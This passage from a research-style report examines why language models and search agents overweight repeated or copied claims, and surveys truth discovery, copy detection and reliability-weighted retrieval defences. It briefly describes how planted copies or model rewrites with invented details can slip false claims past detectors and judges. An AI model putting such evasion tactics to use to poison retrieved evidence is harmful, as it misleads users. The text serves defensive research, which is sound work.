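The instruction increased Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 at δ = 0 but reduced it by 0.030 at δ = 1, where counting each source once is exactly right. So without the instruction, the model made substantial errors with pure copies, even though the prompt described how the reports depended on each other. Overcounting the copies could explain these errors, but the size of the improvement alone does not show whether the model erred in that direction.

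GPT-6 Luna closely followed the instruction about copies in only 165 of the 744 cases at δ = 0, yet its answers improved slightly. Compliance with such an instruction is different from accuracy, so a developer who checks only compliance could adopt an instruction that makes a model's answers worse.

This problem specified which reports shared a source and how strongly they were related. A search agent rarely has either fact. A model that solves the problem perfectly may still fail to detect that three web pages copied one blog.

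### Repeated evidence in research agents

Search agents often reissue a query and retrieve a page they have already opened, which exposes them to the same content repeatedly. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this repetition affects what agents use. They built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 research questions, and used it to examine products from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, along with an open-source agent from Salesforce. They chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had made many errors on them, and created the other 25 by altering answerable questions to make them unanswerable.

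Zhan and colleagues reconstructed each agent's steps from its web interface or records, grouped the retrieved passages by similarity, and checked which groups the agent had used. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of small groups and 74.4% of large ones. All six agents ignored small groups more often, with gaps ranging from 6.4 percentage points for Qwen to 12.4 for OpenAI's agent. The researchers call this preference for frequently repeated evidence "homogeneity bias".

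The study's way of counting could produce the same pattern even if agents had no preference for larger groups. A group counted as used if the agent used at least one of its passages, so a large group had more chances. If an agent picked each passage at random with 5% probability, it would use about 10% of groups with two passages and 40% of groups with ten. The large groups were also slightly more relevant on average. The finding is compatible with repetition bias, but an experiment that added copies to an agent's search results would provide much stronger evidence.

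Zhan and colleagues also found an "anchor effect", in which agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of their research, even when what they retrieved tended to become more relevant. The agents may rely too much on early evidence, or they may have less need for new passages because they have already found the answer.

*DeepRewind* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It gave a research agent built on GPT-4o initial evidence that supported the right conclusion, contradicted it or distracted from it. All three kinds reduced the agent's performance, and contradictory evidence reduced it the most. Early evidence can therefore affect the final report, at least in an agent built on this older model.

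Repetition adds less when a single document is already persuasive. In the earlier experiment with research agents and misleading documents, documents after the first made little difference, just as copies made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash after one report.

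## Why repetition has this effect

Three copies of the Tarnholt blog can outweigh the archive's page even though they add no evidence. There are at least four possible reasons. Attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier text, may add up across the copies. Circuits that copy earlier text may make a repeated date more likely to reappear. Models may have learned that frequently stated claims are more often true. Training to answer from supplied documents may also make models accept whatever those documents contain.

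More than one of these explanations could be right, but some have better evidence than others. Researchers have shown, by intervening inside models, that attention and copying circuits affect what a model takes from its context, but they have not shown that either causes repetition bias. It is still conjecture that models learned to use frequency as a cue, or that training made them too accepting of documents.

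### Attention adds up over copies

At each position in a text, components called attention heads collect information from the text so far. A head gives each position i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, and a position with a larger weight contributes more to the head's output.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each page is a single position. If the blog and the archive have equal scores, each gets half the weight. If the blog's page appears twice, each of the three pages gets a third, so the blog's date gets two thirds. For the archive to get as much weight as the two copies combined, its score must be higher than theirs by ln 2, or about 0.69, because exp(ln 2) = 2. With n copies, its score must be higher by ln n.

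| Copies of the blog | Combined weight of the copies | Advantage the archive needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.30 |

This illustration doesn't model a whole network. Real heads weigh tokens rather than pages. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, with other processing between them.

Still, the calculation fits several results. In the table test by Schuster and colleagues, repeating one user's table had a large effect, while adding a second username above a single table had a small one. The repeated table adds many lines for heads to draw on, while the username adds only a few tokens. Paraphrases should have a similar effect if heads give them similar scores, and Naphade found that paraphrases of one page changed more answers than separate pages did. The calculation could also explain why Ross and colleagues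 found that identical copies didn't help models answer questions when nothing contradicted the documents, since the copies would mostly take weight from each other.

Other results don't fit this explanation. Extra copies should never reduce a claim's share of the weight, but in the fact-checking experiment by Metales and colleagues, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer false claims after ten copies than after three, and prompt length did not explain phi4's drop. Llama 3.2 also accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The outlets' names might have changed the attention scores, but nobody measured them. If we can assume whatever scores fit each result, the explanation no longer predicts how the number of copies affects acceptance.

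In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis provide causal evidence that models read claims through attention. They gave models a problem with a proposed answer, then blocked attention to that answer in a band of later layers. In seven models, this removed 39% to 71% of the proposed answer's effect. On systems of linear equations, where later text repeated the answer, blocking attention to its original position removed only 2.5% of the effect in a Llama model and 24% in a Qwen model. The models could apparently still read the answer from the copies.

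So copies give a claim extra routes to the answer, as the attention explanation requires. This does not establish that the weights add up as in the table. An experimenter could test that by leaving three copies in the context and blocking attention to two of them. If the model then answered as it does after one copy, attention to the extra copies would be responsible for the effect of repetition.

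Even then, the softmax formula would not make the bias unavoidable. Schuster and colleagues reduced it by up to 79.2% in Gemma-3 4B with further training and a changed prompt, without changing how the network computes attention.

### Circuits that copy earlier text

Some attention heads help a model continue a pattern that has already occurred. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, these "induction heads" attend to the earlier B and make another B more likely:

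[A] [B] … [A] → [B]

After a model writes "The Tarnholt bridge opened in", an induction head could attend to whatever followed those words on the retrieved pages. If three pages continue with 1921 and one with 1911, the head has more places to copy 1921 from.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether models depend on induction heads. They identified these heads by repeating sequences of 50 random tokens, so that meaning could not help, and measuring how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. They then replaced the output of the highest-scoring heads with an average value. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

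In one task, Llama-3-8B was given ten labelled examples and had to determine whether a new sequence of letters followed a pattern such as X H X H. Its accuracy was 91.3%. Disabling the 1% of its attention heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Disabling a random 1% reduced it only to 85.9%.

The heads also help the model match patterns when the words differ. In another task, the model had to recognize pairs of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal, from examples with different word pairs. Disabling the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% when random heads were disabled. When Crosbie and Shutova left the high-scoring heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one, accuracy was 82.2%. This approximate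 matching could let the same heads respond to paraphrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an early study of these heads, similarly treats literal copying as a special case of translation, from English into English.

Induction heads are only partly responsible for copying from the context. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and found that it contributed to copying. Disabling the same layer's feed-forward network, which does not use attention, had a similar or larger effect. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward network and by 1.41 without the head. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which copying ability fell almost steadily as they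 removed heads, starting with the weakest copiers. This suggests that nearly every head does some copying.

None of these experiments used retrieved documents that made factual claims, so the link to repetition bias is an inference. If exact copying were the main cause, identical reports should be more persuasive than reworded ones. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, this was true of Llama 3.2, but phi4 accepted both at about the same rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the reworded reports more often. Approximate matching weakens this prediction, since every reworded report still contained the same name and false detail.

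The form of the answers is harder to explain by copying. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between "A" and "B", Naphade between "Yes" and "No", and Metales and colleagues between "True" and "False". The documents repeated facts or arguments, not these labels. Copying "1921" doesn't directly make "A" or "True" more likely, so some other process would have to turn a stronger signal for the date into the matching label.

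A model can also distinguish a proposed answer from the same number used in another role. When Kawada and Kellis kept a number in the same place in the prompt but attributed it to an unrelated problem, a Llama model's acceptance of it fell from 85.7% to 33.1%. A copying circuit could explain the remaining effect, but the number's stated role mattered more. This pattern did not hold in a Qwen model, where the unrelated number gained more probability than the proposed answer.

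### Frequency as a learned sign of truth

Repetition bias might also come from a useful pattern in ordinary text. People who get a fact wrong often make different mistakes, so a claim that many writers state may be true more often than a claim that only one states. A model trained on such text could learn to favour repeated claims.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that at least three of the pages retrieved for a question agree on a claim in 30% of cases where the claim is true and 5% of cases where it is false. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.30/0.05 = 6. If websites begin to copy false claims automatically and the 5% rises to 30%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and agreement is no longer evidence that a claim is true. A model that had learned to trust agreement before this change would continue to trust it.

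Metales and colleagues show that such a rule can fail badly. In their simulated stream of news, each false claim arrived with ten copies, while half of the true claims had a single original source. Accepting any claim after three reports let in every false claim and only a quarter of the true ones.

If models learned this cue from many different publishers, the number of outlets should matter as well as the number of repetitions. Llama 3.2 fits this prediction, because it accepted copies from three outlets but not from one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for differently worded reports also fits, since separate writers rarely choose the same words. The fall in acceptance after ten copies could fit too, if long runs of identical text in the training data were often spam. But nobody predicted that fall in advance, and because the explanation can account for a rise and a fall equally well, either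 result gives it little support.

The effect of labels is more informative. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, a note that three reports were reprints of one story stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the false claims, even though all the copies remained. Simple totals of attention or opportunities for copying can't explain this unless something that responds to the note's meaning can override them. A learned rule about evidence could include an exception for reprints. But the note had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, so if they learned a similar rule, it lacked the exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used up to 128 tokens of reasoning before each answer, which the experimenters couldn't switch off and which may have helped it apply the note.

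A simpler explanation may be that language models are trained to predict the next token. A date that has appeared three times in a document is likely to appear again, whether or not it is right, so a model could favour it as the most likely continuation.

Training experiments could separate these possibilities. Song and colleagues have shown that small models learn to favour an invented shop that usually supplied the better product. Researchers could similarly train one model on text where repeated claims are usually true and another on text where they are usually false, with each claim repeated equally often in both. If both models favoured repeated claims to the same extent, the bias would not depend on a learned connection between frequency and truth.

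### Training to rely on documents

Developers want a model to use the documents it receives, particularly when they are newer than its training data. If training rewards answers that agree with those documents, and the documents are usually right, the model could learn to accept them without much checking.

This would explain why some models are so easily persuaded by a single source. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, needed only one report to accept nearly all the false claims about invented people. Kawada and Kellis found similar behaviour on logic puzzles, where models adopted proposed solutions even though they could detect that the solutions broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected every one of these solutions when asked to check them, then adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle. All twelve models tested adopted at least 93% of the solutions they had rejected.

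Acceptance also varies between models of the same size. On word problems, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the proposed answer in 25,322 of 77,242 trials, compared with 34,564 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Training is the most likely explanation, but the comparison does not show which part of it was responsible or whether the developers intended this result.

The prompt may matter as much as the training. Naphade told the models to assign probabilities "based only on the information provided", which rules out much of what a sceptical reader would do. Comparing a model before and after instruction training, with the same documents but without that sentence in the prompt, would help to separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

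Reliance on documents also can't fully explain repetition bias, because it predicts high acceptance after the first report but doesn't explain why a second copy should add more. When the blog and the archive disagree, both are in the context, so a general tendency to accept documents doesn't favour either. This tendency can make a model receptive to copies, but some other process must cause the model to give a repeated claim more weight.

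### A common rule for combining evidence

Kawada and Kellis propose a rule that could link several of these effects. Let L be the log-odds of an answer, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of a rival answer. When a new message supports the answer, the rule is

L(after) = w · L(before) + t

Here w is the weight the model keeps on its existing view, and t is the push from the message. Under Bayes' rule, w = 1. In nine models working on arithmetic problems, w ranged from about 0.20 to 0.65, so each message partly displaced the model's existing view.

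Take w = 0.5 and t = 2 for the bridge, and suppose that parametric knowledge initially puts 1921 at log-odds of −4, or about 2%. One report raises this to 0.5 × (−4) + 2 = 0, or 50%. The next report acts on the new value:

| Reports of 1921 | Rule with w = 0.5 | Bayes' rule, independent reports | Bayes' rule, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
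| 3 | 95% | 88% | 12% |

Each further report adds less than the one before, while the weight of the original view falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. This suggests how a series of similar pages could override a fact the model had learned correctly. Search agents may be especially exposed because they usually receive their results as tool output. In all nine models, w was lower for an answer from a tool than for one from a user, and in Gemma-4-E4B it was zero.

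Kawada and Kellis tested combinations of messages only on arithmetic, although their full study covered twelve open models, eight subjects and more than ten million trials. A second, different message that agreed with the first added less, as the rule predicts. The rule predicted a shortfall of 47% to 91% of the first message's effect, and the measured shortfall was 39% to 71%. The second message's effect depended on the model's view after the first message, and hardly at all on its original view.

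The rule is least accurate for exact repetition, the case that matters most here. It predicts that repeating a message should have the same further effect as adding a different message of equal strength, but most models largely discounted the repeat. This seems to contradict the table test, in which repeating a table reversed the models' preferences. However, the arithmetic messages had no competing message and the models could work out the answer themselves, whereas the two conflicting tables described a fictional person, about whom the models had no other information.

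The evidence on order conflicts too. Under the rule, later messages should weigh more, and they did in the arithmetic test. But Naphade found that early documents had an advantage: Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came first. The rule therefore summarizes well how short messages combine in one kind of task, but it needs further terms for duplicates and perhaps for long documents. It also doesn't explain why w is below 1.

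Models were much more likely to adopt a wrong answer that they already tended to give. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common mistake in 65.4% of trials and comparable wrong answers in 6.4%. Copying on the web could therefore influence a model twice, during training and again during search. A date that many websites have copied is more likely to be in a model's training data, so the model may already tend to give that date when a search returns the same websites.

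### Comparison with the illusory truth effect

People also tend to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The classic study is *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). Schuster and colleagues summarize the research as showing that repeating a statement once makes people rate it as more accurate, whether it is true or false. They cite *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (Begg, Anas and Farinacci, 1992) as evidence that repetition can outweigh the credibility of the source.

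The table test had a similar result, with a repeated table from a social media user outweighing one from a government agency. Both Schuster and colleagues and Naphade make the comparison. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) reports that the effect extends to claims that contradict what people know. Similarly, reports made language models more likely to accept false claims about familiar facts, though the models accepted far fewer of these than false claims about invented people.

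Repetition may influence people and models for different reasons. Psychologists usually attribute the human effect to familiarity, which a person can feel after forgetting where a statement came from. A model that processes three copies in one context has all of them available, word for word and with their sources, so forgetting the source can't explain its mistake. Repetition alone also doesn't always persuade a model. For example, Llama 3.2 rejected three copies from one outlet.

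Repetition during training is a closer parallel, because the model later answers without the original text. Metales and colleagues report that Churina and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen 2.5 models on text with increasing shares of false claims, and that the models' answers changed sharply as the share rose. That test varied the amount of false text but did not compare copies of a claim with independent reports of it.

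Metales and colleagues tested a small Qwen model with false claims about invented people. The model absorbed 86% of the claims when it trained on every copy and 83% when each claim was accepted only at its first report, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their method replayed accepted claims during later training, so the model could meet a claim from a single report many times. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many claims a model would absorb after one exposure.

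## Calculating source reliability and detecting copies

The probability calculations for the Tarnholt bridge depended on knowing how often each source was right and which ones had copied. A retrieval system usually lacks this information, but it can sometimes estimate it by comparing how the sources answer many questions or how they are worded.

### Truth discovery step by step

Truth discovery algorithms estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. The two estimates depend on each other, because a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is more likely to be true if reliable sources make it. The algorithm usually starts by trusting all sources equally. It then scores each claim by the reliability of the sources that make it, scores each source by its claims, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

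Suppose four sources gave these made-up answers about Tarnholt without copying each other, and each question has only two possible answers:

| Question | Archive | Newspaper | Guidebook | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town hall built | 1880 | 1880 | 1880 | 1890 |
| Mill closed | 1954 | 1954 | 1964 | 1954 |
| Station opened | 1872 | 1872 | 1872 | 1875 |
| Great flood | 1903 | 1903 | 1908 | 1903 |
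| Bridge opened | 1911 | – | 1921 | 1921 |

In the first round, every source has one vote, so 1921 wins by two votes to one. The archive has given the winning answer to four of its five questions and scores 0.8, while the guidebook and the forum score 0.6 each. In the second round, each vote is weighted by ln[A / (1 − A)], where A is the source's score. The archive's vote has a weight of 1.39 and the other two total 0.81, so 1911 now wins. The guidebook's and the forum's scores drop to 0.4 each, and later rounds don't change the answer. Using the scores themselves as weights would have left 1921 ahead by 1.2 to 0.8.

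Yin and colleagues introduced TruthFinder, an early algorithm of this kind, in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007). It calculated the probability that at least one of a claim's sources was right and ignored the sources that gave a different answer, as Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava explain in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Three sources with an accuracy of 0.6 would then give 1921 a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94, while an archive with an accuracy of 0.9 would give 1911 a probability of 0.90, even though the bridge can't have opened in both years. TruthFinder reduced such overconfidence with a dampening factor, which also made a rough allowance for copying.

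### The log-odds vote

Dong and colleagues calculate the probability of each answer from all the sources, including those that disagree with it. If the sources are independent, the score of a value v is

C(v) = Σ ln[n · A(S) / (1 − A(S))]

The sum runs over the sources S that give v, A(S) is the accuracy of a source, and n is the number of false values a source could have given. The probability of v is e^C(v) divided by the sum of e^C over all possible values. A source's accuracy is the average probability of its claims, which avoids giving infinite weight to a source whose claims have all been accepted so far.

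With one false alternative, the formula is the one in the example above. A source with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and three sources with an accuracy of 0.6 get 3 × ln 1.5, or 1.22. One good source therefore outweighs three mediocre ones, but not when there are more ways to be wrong:

| False alternatives | One source at 0.9 | Three sources at 0.6 | Probability that the one source is right |
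|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.89 | 3.30 | 39% |
| 10 | 4.50 | 8.12 | 3% |

The three sources gain because separate mistakes seldom fall on the same wrong year, which doesn't hold if they copied.

### How shared errors reveal copying

Two reliable sources often agree without copying, so a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer. Dong and colleagues turn this into a probability of copying with three parameters: the error rate ε, the number of false values n, and the share c of its values that a copier copies. Each fact that both sources mention changes the odds that one copied from the other:

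| Comparison | Factor | With ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) | × 1.2 |
| Same false value | (cn + ε − cε) / ε | × 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | × 0.2 |

Suppose the initial probability of copying between two websites is 0.2. If they agree on five claims and all five are correct, the probability rises to 0.38. If one of the five is false, it rises to 0.995.

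The factor of 400 assumes that all wrong values are equally likely. A misleading plaque in Tarnholt could lead many visitors to the same wrong date, and the formula would treat them as copiers. Dong and colleagues allow for this in a variant that treats a shared false value as weaker evidence of copying when that value is common.

Once the algorithm has a probability of copying, it multiplies each source's weight by

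I(S) = Π [1 − c · P(S, S₀)]

where P(S, S₀) is the probability that one of the two sources copied from the other, and the product runs over the sources it has already counted for the same value. For the bridge, let n be 10 and c be 0.8, and let each pair of the three websites have a 0.9 probability of copying. The first website counts in full, the second at 0.28 and the third at 0.08. Their combined score falls from 8.12 to 3.68, below the archive's 4.50.

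### How a copied majority misleads the loop

Finding shared errors requires knowing which values are false, which is what the algorithm is meant to determine. If it ignores copying at the start, it may never correct the resulting mistakes. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all five, but sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with some changes. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for three of the scientists. Sources 3 and 4 then appear to be right every time and source 1 only twice, so the next round gives the copied errors even more weight. On this data, TruthFinder accepts all five of source 3's values.

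The algorithm that checks for copying from the first round on also starts with a poor estimate, an 87% probability of copying between sources 1 and 2, which share three correct answers. After the first vote, it calculates that all their shared answers are probably true and lowers the probability to 18%. When it also estimates accuracy, it gets all five employers right from the fourth round on, and its final accuracy scores are 0.97 for source 1 and 0.40 for source 3.

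In larger simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote. Dong and colleagues also tested deliberate falsification, in which a group of sources gave the same false value against 25 ordinary ones. When the members copied everything from their leader, even 1,000 of them could not get one false value accepted. When the leader was right about everything else and the members copied only 80% of its values, four falsifiers were enough to get one false value accepted, but such a group needed more than 700 members to get five accepted.

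Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 real listings from 877 online bookshops, using it to identify who wrote each computer-science book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A simple vote was right for 71%, estimating the shops' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, and also allowing for copying raised it to 87%. The algorithm flagged 508 pairs of shops for possible copying, but the check covered only the author lists, not whether these shops had copied. The shops that others apparently copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among ten of them was right for only 58% of the books.

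### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 extraction systems to collect 2.8 billion facts of the form (subject, property, value), such as (Tarnholt bridge, opening year, 1911). A page's trust score was the estimated probability that a value it gives is correct.

Most of the errors came from the extraction systems rather than the pages. In an invented example, four web pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction systems of varying quality produce 12 results for each nationality. Counting these results would give a tie and attribute statements to pages that never made them. The model therefore estimates separately whether a page states a value, whether the value is true, and how accurate each extraction system is.

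The researchers could score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. For 2,000 randomly selected sites, the trust score was almost unrelated to PageRank, which is based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by trust. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9. They judged 85 of them trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

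Using Freebase, an existing database of facts, to set the initial trust scores instead of starting with equal trust reduced the model's average squared error from 0.105 to 0.054. The researchers also used Freebase to judge the results, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. Still, outside knowledge of this kind could help stop copied claims from winning the first round by majority. The system had no other protection against copying, because the available detection methods did not scale to billions of pages.

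### Two uses in retrieval-augmented generation

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates how reliable each source is through repeated weighted voting. A language model answers a set of test questions several times, each time using documents from only one source. The system discards answers that the documents don't support and groups the rest by meaning. All sources start with a weight of 1, and a weighted vote selects an answer to each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the selected ones, not counting "I don't know". The system then recalculates the weights and repeats the vote. For a user's question, it consults only the four most reliable sources that have relevant documents.

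In one example, two sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018, and a third gave the correct date, November 2017. The system chose the 2017 date because it had estimated the third source's reliability at 0.89 and that of the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

Most of the tests used simulated sources that mixed true and false documents in known proportions. With GPT-4o-mini and a thousand sources, RA-RAG answered 76.8% of questions correctly, compared with 78.0% when it consulted every source, and used 99.1% fewer tokens. Hwang and colleagues also report that it was much more robust to unreliable sources than an unweighted vote. If most sources gave the same false answers to the test questions, however, the loop would score the accurate minority as unreliable and could not recover. It also has no step for detecting copies.

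A smaller test used real claims by two politicians and one social media user, which the system checked against Google News:

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Social media user | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close, but the news search may have returned articles by the fact-checkers themselves. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better suited to heavily fact-checked news than to specialized subjects. It would also react slowly if someone hacked a reliable account.

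Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, take reliability from the search ranking instead of estimating it, arguing that search engines have spent decades making their top results hard to manipulate. Their system asks a language model to answer the question from each document separately. An entailment model then compares every pair of answers, and the system links two documents if the probability that their answers contradict each other is at least 0.5. It keeps the largest set of documents with no links between them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. In an example with five documents, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are both consistent, so the system keeps the first three.

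Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no malicious document if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and there are enough documents. The proof also requires the entailment model to make few errors. When two of ten documents are malicious, the model must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 6.25% of pairs of honest answers. When four of twenty are malicious, the limit is about 3.1%. If the model makes no errors, the method works against any malicious minority.

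The Tarnholt pages violate the first assumption even though no attacker is involved. The copies on the three websites agree with each other and contradict the archive, so they form the largest consistent set. The system would discard the archive's page even if it ranked first, because it uses rank only to break ties.

### Different topics and little overlap

A single score per source can be misleading if the source is more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose a website is right about 95 of 100 films but only one of five bridges. Its overall accuracy is 0.91, which gives it a weight of 2.37 on a question with two possible answers. Its record on bridges alone would give it a weight of −1.39, so its support for an answer about a bridge would count against that answer. The Google researchers similarly found that some sites earned high scores for facts outside their main subject or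 for trivial ones, such as a Hindi film site that correctly listed each film's language as Hindi.

Separate scores for each subject would solve this problem but leave fewer facts for each score. A source that gets four out of five facts right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.96. In the Google data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts. The researchers merged such pages with others from the same site, which provided more facts for each score but could also combine pages by careful and careless authors.

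Sources must also answer some of the same questions before an algorithm can compare them. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 (less than 1%) had ten or more books in common. Sources about a small town's bridge may not overlap at all, and each would then keep its starting score. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, who built a truth discovery system called VERA, point out that estimates are especially hard to make early in a crisis, when few observers have reported. They also conclude that no single method works best in every case.

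### Finding copied text with shingles and MinHash

When there are too few shared facts to reveal copying, the wording may still do so. The standard method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of words called shingles. "The Tarnholt bridge opened to traffic in May 1921" contains five shingles of five words, from "The Tarnholt bridge opened to" to "to traffic in May 1921". The similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either:

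J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Changing "traffic" to "vehicles" alters four of the five shingles, so the similarity of the two sentences is only 1/9. Changing one word in a 300-word article would usually leave the similarity at about 0.97.

Comparing 200,000 articles pair by pair would take some 20 billion comparisons of long shingle lists. MinHash replaces each list with a short fingerprint. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals J, because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to produce it, and the numbers match only if that shingle is in both texts. Metales and colleagues used 64 hash functions in their study of copied news, and the share of the 64 numbers that match estimates J to within about 0.06. The program then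 sorts the fingerprints into groups so that it compares only likely matches.

The detector linked 92% of 200 edited news articles to their originals. Each had lost the agency's credit, its first line and its last 30%, as might happen when a newspaper edits an agency story. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked to rewrite the same articles in their own words while keeping every fact, name and number, the detector caught none of the 600 rewrites. The median similarity between phi4's versions and the originals was 0.04, below the threshold of 0.6.

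### Entity novelty

A rewrite that changes every sentence still tends to contain the same names, dates and figures, while a reporter who investigates separately usually adds some. Metales and colleagues therefore measure how many of the items in a later report r are missing from an earlier one o:

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

A later report's novelty score is the share of its names, dates, numbers and quotations that don't appear in the earlier report. A score below 0.4 marks the later report as a copy. If a web page about a bridge contains ten such items and eight are in an earlier blog post, the page scores 0.2. An engineer's diary with seven new items out of ten would score 0.7.

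The test identified 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. The figure for phi4 fell to 74% when the model was told to add invented details. A simpler comparison of weighted word counts distinguished rewrites from independent reports about as well overall.

The test did poorly on copying by journalists. It recognized only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles with a common source, because journalists add details when they rework a story. None of the methods that Metales and colleagues tried separated these articles well from independent reports. The original shingle comparison did best, because some journalists keep long passages from the source.

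Novelty also measures names and numbers rather than claims. If a local historian's correction repeated the blog's details and changed only the date, to 1911, the test would probably classify it as a copy.

### Showing a model one report per chain

A system can use such detectors to remove copies before a model reads them. Metales and colleagues linked matching reports into chains and showed a judge, the model that decides whether to accept a claim, only the earliest report in each. For the most realistic test, they inserted made-up and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The table gives the share of claims that each judge accepted:

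| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, copied | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, rewritten by a model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, rewritten with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from coordinated sources that did not copy | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

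With both models, removing the copies succeeded where a note labelling them as reprints had failed.

Phi4's acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, a loss of almost a third of the true claims it had accepted before. Half of the true claims came from a single original source, so Llama 3.2 had probably accepted some of them because of reprints that added no evidence. The detectors wrongly merged only 1.2% of the independent chains behind true claims, too few to explain much of the loss.

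The result for plain copies is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find the chains of copied articles. The rewrites don't have this problem, but they were all generated by phi4 from 20 original articles for each type. The judges also saw only the outlet and the sentence with the claim.

In a separate simulation that included stronger judges, the benefit was smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of copied false claims fell from 63% to 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 65%, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most about one point. Flash usually accepts a claim from a single report, so removing the others makes less difference. The simulation also assumed that the detector misses each copy independently. With ten copies and a detection rate of 92%, at least one goes undetected 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and the judge receives what looks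 like a second source. An attacker could raise this chance by publishing more copies. On the real articles, the misses were concentrated in a few chains, and the detectors could also link a copy to any other copy they had already found, so fewer false claims reached the judge with apparent confirmation.

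## Getting models to act on source credibility

Suppose a system already has a reliability score for each of the Tarnholt pages, or a record showing that three of them copied one blog. This information is useful only if it changes the answer. Researchers have tried four main ways of making it do so:

| Route | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels in the prompt | The text the model receives | Almost nothing |
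| Training | The model's parameters | Training examples, and a model the developer can train |
| Attention | How much the model draws on each document | Access to the model's internal calculations |
| Separate assessment | The material that reaches the model before it writes | Extra searches or extra runs of a model |

### Instructions and labels in the prompt

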